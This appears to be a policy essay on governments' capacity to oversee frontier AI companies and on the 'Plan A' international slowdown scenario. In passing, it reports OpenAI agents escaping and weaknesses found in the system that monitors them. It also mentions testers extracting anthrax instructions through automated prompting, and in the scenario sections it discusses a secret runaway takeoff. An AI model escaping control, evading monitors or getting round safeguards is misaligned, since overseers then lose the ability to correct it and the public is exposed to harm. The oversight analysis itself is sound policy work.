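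More staff would not make the institute less dependent on companies' goodwill. The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, but the institute describes having "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both may be true, since each company decides what to share. After OpenAI's agents escaped in July, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (2026) asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough. Later that month, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told another committee only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

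CAISI has published several evaluations, but the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) finds no public record of how other agencies use them. The three evaluations that the paper lists are all of Chinese models, although the companies that the US government might one day have to restrain are mostly American.

The EU has the opposite problem. Its AI Office has legal power, but *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) concludes that European governments have limited awareness of what the most advanced AI can do. Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and few leading researchers work there. The AI Office gets some of its technical help from METR, an American nonprofit that AI companies give access to voluntarily.

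### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's November assessment of Anthropic gives an idea of the inside information a government lacks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from August 12 to October 29 the evaluators held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

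The published evidence is mainly an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other reasonable assumptions give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A legislator who saw only this range couldn't tell whether the pace of progress had hardly changed or nearly tripled. METR based its firmer conclusion, and its guess that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

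METR quotes Anthropic as saying that it made the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is serious, because a list of the methods that work would be valuable to a rival, and a faster rival would make the race more dangerous. But it is a much stronger reason for not publishing the evidence than for keeping it from public officials. In a letter of December 4, Pip White (2026), who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused to give the unredacted report to a House of Commons committee and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

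Outside access did make public information somewhat more accurate. Anthropic's public risk report in August estimated that its research had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two but called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. People outside Anthropic learned this almost four months later. In May, METR (2026) had also found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

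METR still depended on Anthropic's permission for access. It had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, which a regulator would want to know, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. One member of its team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

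The assessment used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, which the British institute could easily spare. Governments know so little about what happens inside AI companies mainly because they have no right to inspect them.

### Evaluators who stay

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks and company equipment in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company can still require some redactions. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the law Amodei wants would give such evaluators "employee-like access".

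The main gain would be time, because an evaluator in the building could study a model as soon as staff began using it. A company can use a model for months, including to help build its successor, before the public hears of it. Early access matters even in the EU, because the AI Office has clear powers over models on the European market but less clear ones over a model that a company keeps to itself. Permanent evaluators could also examine how a company supervises its AI. In a three-week exercise at OpenAI, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own agents. OpenAI reports that it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

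Boeing's delegates show how an arrangement like this can fail, since the company paid them and its managers stood between them and the FAA. American nuclear power stations have a better model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors on site, and they report to the commission, which can order a reactor to shut down. METR's staff resemble the nuclear inspectors in who pays them, but what they may disclose is closer to what Boeing's delegates could. If they found something alarming, no American official would have a clear power to stop the training run.

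### Governments as customers

American agencies now have several ways to buy commercial AI. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to the federal government for $1, and that December the Pentagon opened a platform with Google's Gemini to about three million military and civilian personnel. In a later memorandum, the president told national security agencies to speed up their access to advanced models. But the government seems to be learning little from buying AI. The Wilson Center reports that Congress's auditors found four agencies, including the one that negotiates these deals for other agencies, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

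Regulators have also started to use AI to write rules. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. Officials would still review the drafts, and nothing suggests that Gemini's drafts would favour Google. But Google's parent company also owns Waymo, and the department's road safety agency, NHTSA, regulates Waymo's driverless cars. NHTSA could end up relying on a sister company of a firm it regulates to write its rules. Staff who only edit drafts may also find it harder to notice what a draft leaves out.

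The British government has promised £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. In the same announcement, the AI minister warns against relying entirely on technology from overseas. The laboratory may well save lives, and the credits let it do more than the Treasury would pay for. But a future minister who wanted to restrict these two companies would be restricting the laboratory's largest supporters.

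None of this shows that governments depend on AI companies, because a ministry may buy thousands of licences that few people use. The effects of a dispute between a government and its supplier are a better test of dependence.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's Claude was already in use on classified networks. Anthropic's terms barred using it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, decided that the military's AI contracts should allow any lawful use.

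Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions, and on February 24 Hegseth gave it three days to reconsider. The Pentagon threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would stop defence contractors from using Claude in their military work. It also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the Pentagon would be calling Claude too dangerous to use while treating it as essential.

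Anthropic still refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. American forces reportedly used Claude the next day in strikes on Iran. The Pentagon formalized its designation of Anthropic in early March, and Anthropic sued. On March 26 a federal judge in California blocked much of the government's action, but on April 8 an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another law.

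The Pentagon could not remove Claude at once, even with the president's order and a strong wish to punish Anthropic, but it expected to do so within six months because three other suppliers were ready. Anthropic could also do without the Pentagon. The contract was worth at most $200 million, and three months later investors were discussing valuing the company at thousands of times that amount.

A safety regulator would face a harder problem. If it restricted every model above a certain level of ability, the Pentagon could not switch to OpenAI. The dispute therefore shows that the American government can do without any one AI company, but gives little evidence about whether it could do without all of them.

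The dispute also complicates the idea that AI companies have captured the state, since the government was willing to confront a very valuable company. It wanted to remove limits on how the military used AI, and Hegseth's side made the reasonable argument that elected officials should decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. A few months later, in June, the same administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest model over safety concerns, after the company's partners reported ways around the model's safeguards. Washington could evidently find the authority to restrict a model quickly when it wanted to, though the export control did not limit the model's use at home.

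### The economy's stake

Governments also rely on AI companies for economic growth. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software made up about 4% of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. The 92% figure overstates how much growth would have been lost without AI, because the United States imports much of the equipment, and because without the boom interest rates and electricity prices might have been lower, which would have helped other industries. But a president who slowed data centre construction in 2025 would still have risked a stagnant economy, which was a reason not to do it even without lobbying.

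The sharp fall in AI shares this autumn came before Congress had restricted anything. This suggests that restraint would be politically risky, because share prices respond to laws that investors merely expect, and a legislator may be blamed for a fall before casting a vote. Falling prices don't necessarily make an industry easier to regulate. Carmakers got relief from regulation in 1981 because they were losing money and jobs. On the other hand, new rules threaten the economy less once part of the loss has already happened, and voters who lost savings may turn against the companies, as they turned against the banks after 2008. One autumn is too short to show which effect is stronger.

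Some officials have had a personal stake in AI companies. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the British institute and now chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his shares after joining, giving up what turned out to be an enormous gain. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, accepted a senior job at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. In a letter to Parliament, the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), explains that officials learned of this on July 31 and agreed in August that Clifford could remain if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic. The job became public on September 2. Two days later the chair of the science committee called it a clear conflict of interest, and on September 6 Clifford resigned from ARIA. Civil servants had judged the conflict manageable, and he left only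 because it drew public attention.

### Can AI make regulators stronger?

AI tools might restore some of the capacity governments lack. The British institute's testers already use such tools. To get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, too many for four people to type. The British government also plans to spend £70 million on a centre that will use AI to search for security flaws in the country's infrastructure.

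Results from using AI in ordinary government work are mixed. In a British trial of Microsoft's Copilot with 20,000 civil servants, users estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade examined its own smaller trial more closely and found no good evidence that the time saved made the department more productive. A tool called Consult did better at a narrower task. It sorted more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, and its results closely matched those of officials who did the same work.

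Sorting replies is useful to a regulator that receives a hundred thousand of them, but judging whether an AI company's safety case is sound is a very different task. To do that, a regulator would want the most capable model it could get, and only the companies it inspects supply such models. Even METR used Anthropic's models to help analyse Anthropic's data. Using several rival models would help to catch errors that only one of them makes, but it would not help much if every supplier objected to the same rule.

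### The four questions in 2023 and December 2026

In 2023 governments knew very little about advanced AI. Their staff can now break a new model's safeguards within hours, and they sometimes test models before release. But they can't see how companies train their models or how much AI is speeding up the companies' research, and these have become the most important things to know. Governments know much more than they did in 2023, but probably less relative to the companies.

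Hardly any government had legal authority over advanced models in 2023. The EU now has that authority, three American states can demand reports, and the US federal government has used export controls once. Britain's institute, the best equipped of the three new bodies, still can't compel a company to do anything.

Governments' political independence from AI companies has probably declined, though the evidence is thin. In 2023 Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, and few ministries had AI contracts to lose. Governments now count on AI companies for growth, military software and the credits that run a public laboratory. The Pentagon's dispute with an AI company shows that a determined government can still defy one. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, shows British legislators openly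 asking whether safety tests should be compulsory before release.

In 2023, offices that lost access to AI could have carried on as before, because almost nobody had reorganised their work around it. In December 2026, most offices could probably still go back, with some disruption, since most of the people who did the work in 2023 are still employed. The military would need months to go back. A government would cause this disruption only by withdrawing existing models, not by blocking new ones.

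## Would a deliberate slowdown hold?

A government that wants to delay superintelligence has to keep refusing new models for as long as the delay lasts. A *slowdown* is a deliberate reduction in the pace of AI development, and a *pause* is a slowdown to zero for a period. The most detailed plan for a slowdown is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group directed by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In the scenario, superintelligence is on course for 2030, but the United States and China agree in 2029 to hold it back, and it arrives in 2040. The group calls this Plan A.

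Plan A is a recommendation that its authors don't expect governments to follow. They put the chance of it, or something like it, happening at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a long interview with Kokotajlo. The plan is still a useful test case because AI would keep spreading through the economy while governments held back superintelligence. The entrenchment argument suggests that this may be the worst kind of long road for institutions.

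### What the deal requires

The two governments first take joint control of AI chips. This is feasible because only a few companies design the chips and only a few factories make them. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that inspectors would use sales records to find about 98.5% of existing chips. Each country's chips then go into monitored data centres that the other country can inspect.

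AI companies also have to publish how they train their models, though the finished models stay secret. Each country regulates its own companies and can see what other countries allow. Once the monitoring works, governments gradually raise a shared limit on AI's abilities.

| Period | What institutions must do | How far people depend on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | Congress passes a transparency law that changes little; presidential candidates campaign on AI | AI companies are among the world's largest |
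| 2029–2030 | Locate the chips, halt new training, install monitoring and negotiate rules for resuming | People keep using existing models |
| 2031–2032 | Decide which new training methods to ban; confine AI-run industry to special zones; cap American robots at 80 million | Demand is so high that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000 |
| 2033–2034 | Raise the ceiling in step with other countries; pay every citizen a dividend | The economy grows by more than 80% a year |
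| 2035–2037 | Hold AI at the level of top human experts and keep it from escaping | The yearly dividend reaches $1.6 million a person; 8% of Americans have paid work |
| 2038–2040 | Judge whether AI is safe enough to be given more control | AI gets the final say over nuclear weapons |

The economic figures may be far too high. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, forecasts growth of 30–60% a year under the restrictions governments are likely to impose. But even that would double the economy every two or three years, and a society changing that fast would probably come to depend on AI well before 2040.

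### How long it might last

The team estimates that such a deal has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading seriously within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 6.7% a year, since (1 − 0.067)^10 ≈ 0.5. The chance of failure is 29% over five years and 65% over fifteen. It is 53% over the eleven years from 2029 to 2040, and would be 69% if the slowdown had to last until 2046.

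These are judgements, since no country has ever signed a treaty like this. The nearest precedents varied widely in how long they lasted. Alexander notes that the American and Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons lasted for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Plan A would have to outlast at least two American presidential elections, in 2032 and 2036.

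The risk may not stay constant either. The scenario has reliable lie detectors by 2037, which would make cheating harder, and the review gives them about a 70% chance of working in time. But chips and training methods keep improving, so the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed become more dangerous every year. Alexander reports that the team estimates a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement. A slowdown much longer than that would be harder to enforce.

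One of the scenario's authors puts the odds of a great future at 95% after a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50% after a crude one and 20% with none. The crude version is a strict limit on computing power with no exemption for safety research. The 95% applies only if events follow the scenario, so the overall odds also depend on how likely that is. Kokotajlo is less confident and sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A.

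Suppose the deal has a 50% chance of holding, and a great future is 95% likely if it does. If a breakdown left the chance of a great future at 20%, where it would be without a slowdown, the overall chance would be 57.5%. Even if a breakdown ruled out a great future, the overall chance would be 47.5%, still more than double the chance without a slowdown. For an optimist who starts at 80%, the slowdown is a mistake if a breakdown would lower the chance below 65%. People can therefore agree on how fragile the deal is and still disagree about whether to sign it.

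### Compute overhang

The harm from a breakdown would depend largely on *compute overhang*, computing power that builds up during a slowdown and allows a sudden jump when it ends. Under Plan A the new chips serve customers and safety researchers, but someone who broke the deal could switch them to building more capable AI.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, estimates how large the jump could be. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase makes a runaway takeoff about five times faster. A takeoff would therefore be 25 times faster in 2033 than in 2030, and about 600 times faster in 2040. A takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030 would last two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, which is too little time for any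 court or legislature to respond, however well prepared.

*Plan A by AI 2040* argues that speed may not matter so much, because by 2040 researchers should know far more about making AI safe, and neither people nor AI systems would have to run a takeoff at full speed. That is a fair reply if the deal ends calmly, but it is less reassuring if the deal ends because one government suspects another of cheating, since both would then have a reason to hurry.

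The scenario relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" to hold the deal together. America builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China builds its own in Canada. If the deal fails, both countries' new data centres are destroyed and the world returns to roughly the computing power it had before.

Davidson mainly worries that nobody would carry out this threat. It would require destroying the factories that make chips too, along with the robots that could rebuild them, and by then these would be most of the physical economy. China would also lose its gains on the United States, falling from more than half of its rival's computing power in 2040 to only about a tenth after the destruction. The fear of retaliation that stops each side from attacking in nuclear deterrence would here stop each side from enforcing the deal.

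The warning would also be less clear than that of a missile launch, which radar can detect. Governments would probably learn of a secret takeoff from experts who disagreed with each other. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. This might make the threat believable, but only by taking the treaty's most important decision away from the governments that signed it.

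Davidson would prefer to stop building chips and let AI improve slowly through better software. Better software is easier to steal than a data centre, and it may produce AI whose reasoning people can't read. But governments that begin with few chips can add more later, whereas cutting back from many would mean destroying things people rely on. Collingridge's advice to prefer mistakes that are easy to undo also supports starting with few.

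A complete halt, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, would also leave less computing power available. The team thinks even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. Nate Soares still prefers a halt. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes his view that people who rely on AI to solve alignment will probably settle on wrong answers. Dependence on AI would still grow during a halt, as Kokotajlo expects even today's AI to change society as much as the internet did over 20 years. But dependence would grow far more slowly than under Plan A, so enforcing the deal would be less disruptive. Voters would also get less from a halt than from a plan that pays them a dividend, which might make the halt harder to sustain.

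### Who would decide

Inspectors can find out what a company is doing, but somebody still has to decide whether to allow it. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between countries. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators consider it safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban. The critique asks why either country would put its economy at the other's mercy without first agreeing on how to settle disputes like this.

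Kokotajlo replied that muddling through with full information would still be better than the present race, and that he would welcome a better structure. His first claim is probably true, but a treaty that has to last eleven years will produce many such disputes. The United States and China would struggle to agree on a voting rule like the Montreal Protocol's, because neither wants other countries to be able to outvote it.

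Plan A also requires each government to do things it is bad at. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that it requires America to command industry as China does, and China to be as open to auditors as America is. An American president would need money and laws from Congress, and probably the courts' approval. Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing expertise, but not legal authority. Friedman would start with narrow obligations and limited inspections, and treat Plan A as a distant possibility. This approach is more realistic about how governments build capacity, but it would take years that Kokotajlo doesn't expect to have, since his median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

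Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, favours building the means to slow AI down but worries most that international restraint would concentrate power. Halting AI is easier to organise than deciding when it is safe to continue. An international body that approved each new step would need to understand the leading companies' methods, which could concentrate AI development in a few hands. Restraint could also let authoritarian states gain ground.

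The AI Futures Project tries to avoid this concentration by publishing training methods, so that dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. But monitoring the chips creates another kind of power. According to the critique, the plan limits consumer computing with guaranteed privacy to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, while the limit for computing without that guarantee is a million times higher. If people use AI to run their businesses and political campaigns, a government that can read what passes through the data centres can read nearly everything. Kokotajlo thinks that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, and that Plan A would still work with much more private computing. Even so, a later government could drop the privacy rules and keep the monitoring.

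### How a pause can backfire

A badly run pause could do harm, as Bostrom warns, partly through its effect on institutions. A pause may use up political support before that support is most needed. If nothing terrible happens, voters may conclude that the danger was never real, and if people lose jobs because of the pause, voters may turn against AI regulation altogether. Carlsmith warns of this kind of backlash, and of polarisation without any gain in safety.

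An early pause can also waste research. If AI development had paused before 2017, when the design behind today's language models appeared, safety researchers would have had to discard much of what they learned during the pause. The author who gave the 95% estimate would therefore prefer a good five-year slowdown to a bad ten-year one, though he thinks a crude slowdown is probably still better than none.

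Leicht objects that a pause would disturb unusually favourable conditions. In December 2026 only a few companies can build the most capable models, some of them give outside evaluators access, and people can still read much of the reasoning the models write down. During a badly enforced pause, less careful developers could catch up. But these conditions may not last without a pause either. A verified slowdown could protect some of them, because governments could jointly ban AI that reasons in a form people can't read, and no company would fall behind its competitors by complying.

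*AI pause: the case for ASAP* argues the opposite, that pausing once builds the systems and confidence needed to pause again. Inspectors would learn to check data centres, companies would learn that they could survive a pause, and each government would see whether the other kept its word. On this view, waiting for the perfect moment means relying on an untested system in an emergency.

There is some precedent for both sides. The Montreal Protocol's modest first cut led to tighter limits, while the seat-belt interlock turned drivers and Congress against the regulator. The interlock annoyed millions of people every day, whereas the treaty required little of them. A first pause would therefore be more likely to build support if it stopped companies from training new models but left everyone's existing tools alone. A short pause would also leave little overhang.

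### Starting at home

Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that he may regret having nothing important happen in the scenario until the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, because it is easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. He also argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers depend heavily on American advances.

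One domestic proposal is to limit the share of computing power that companies can use for research and development, for example to 20%, with the other 80% reserved for serving customers. Like an early pause, this would give a regulator practice in inspecting data centres. It would not need China's agreement, and nobody would lose an AI system they already use. But the rule would have to count a company's own use of its models as research, or companies could treat their researchers as customers.

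The proposal would limit the consequences of failure less than a pause would. A company freed from the rule could move all its computing power to research overnight, giving research five times the permitted amount. Under the AI Futures Project's assumption about how computing power affects speed, that would make a takeoff about three times faster. The rule might also deepen dependence on AI, because a company with 80% of its chips reserved for customers has a strong reason to find more customers, perhaps by cutting prices.

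### The four questions in 2029 and 2037

In 2029 the governments in the scenario know roughly where the chips are but are still learning how to monitor them. Friedman notes that, by the project's own assessment, work on several essential parts of the monitoring system has not begun or is behind schedule. By 2037 the governments know much more from published research and eight years of inspections, but much of that knowledge comes from AI. Alexander describes politicians and voters relying on AI forecasters, and AI systems do most of the safety research. Few people may still be learning to check the forecasts or the research without AI's help.

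Legal authority is strongest on paper once the treaty exists, and nothing in the scenario takes it away. Political independence improves in one respect, because many companies sell similar AI and none can dominate a regulator. Kokotajlo compares this market to the one for food, where labels list the ingredients. But nine in ten Americans no longer earn wages, and their dividend rises with computing power. They would have good reason to vote for more chips, which would make the overhang worse. Governments would also need their citizens' work far less than they do now, so citizens would lose bargaining power, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

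In 2029 people could keep their existing models while the governments blocked new ones. They still can in 2037, and the block is probably easier to accept because AI at the level of top experts already provides more than most people need. But by then almost nobody could do without the AI they have. The governments could keep refusing superintelligence for years, as long as nobody tested their threat to destroy the machines everyone depends on for food.
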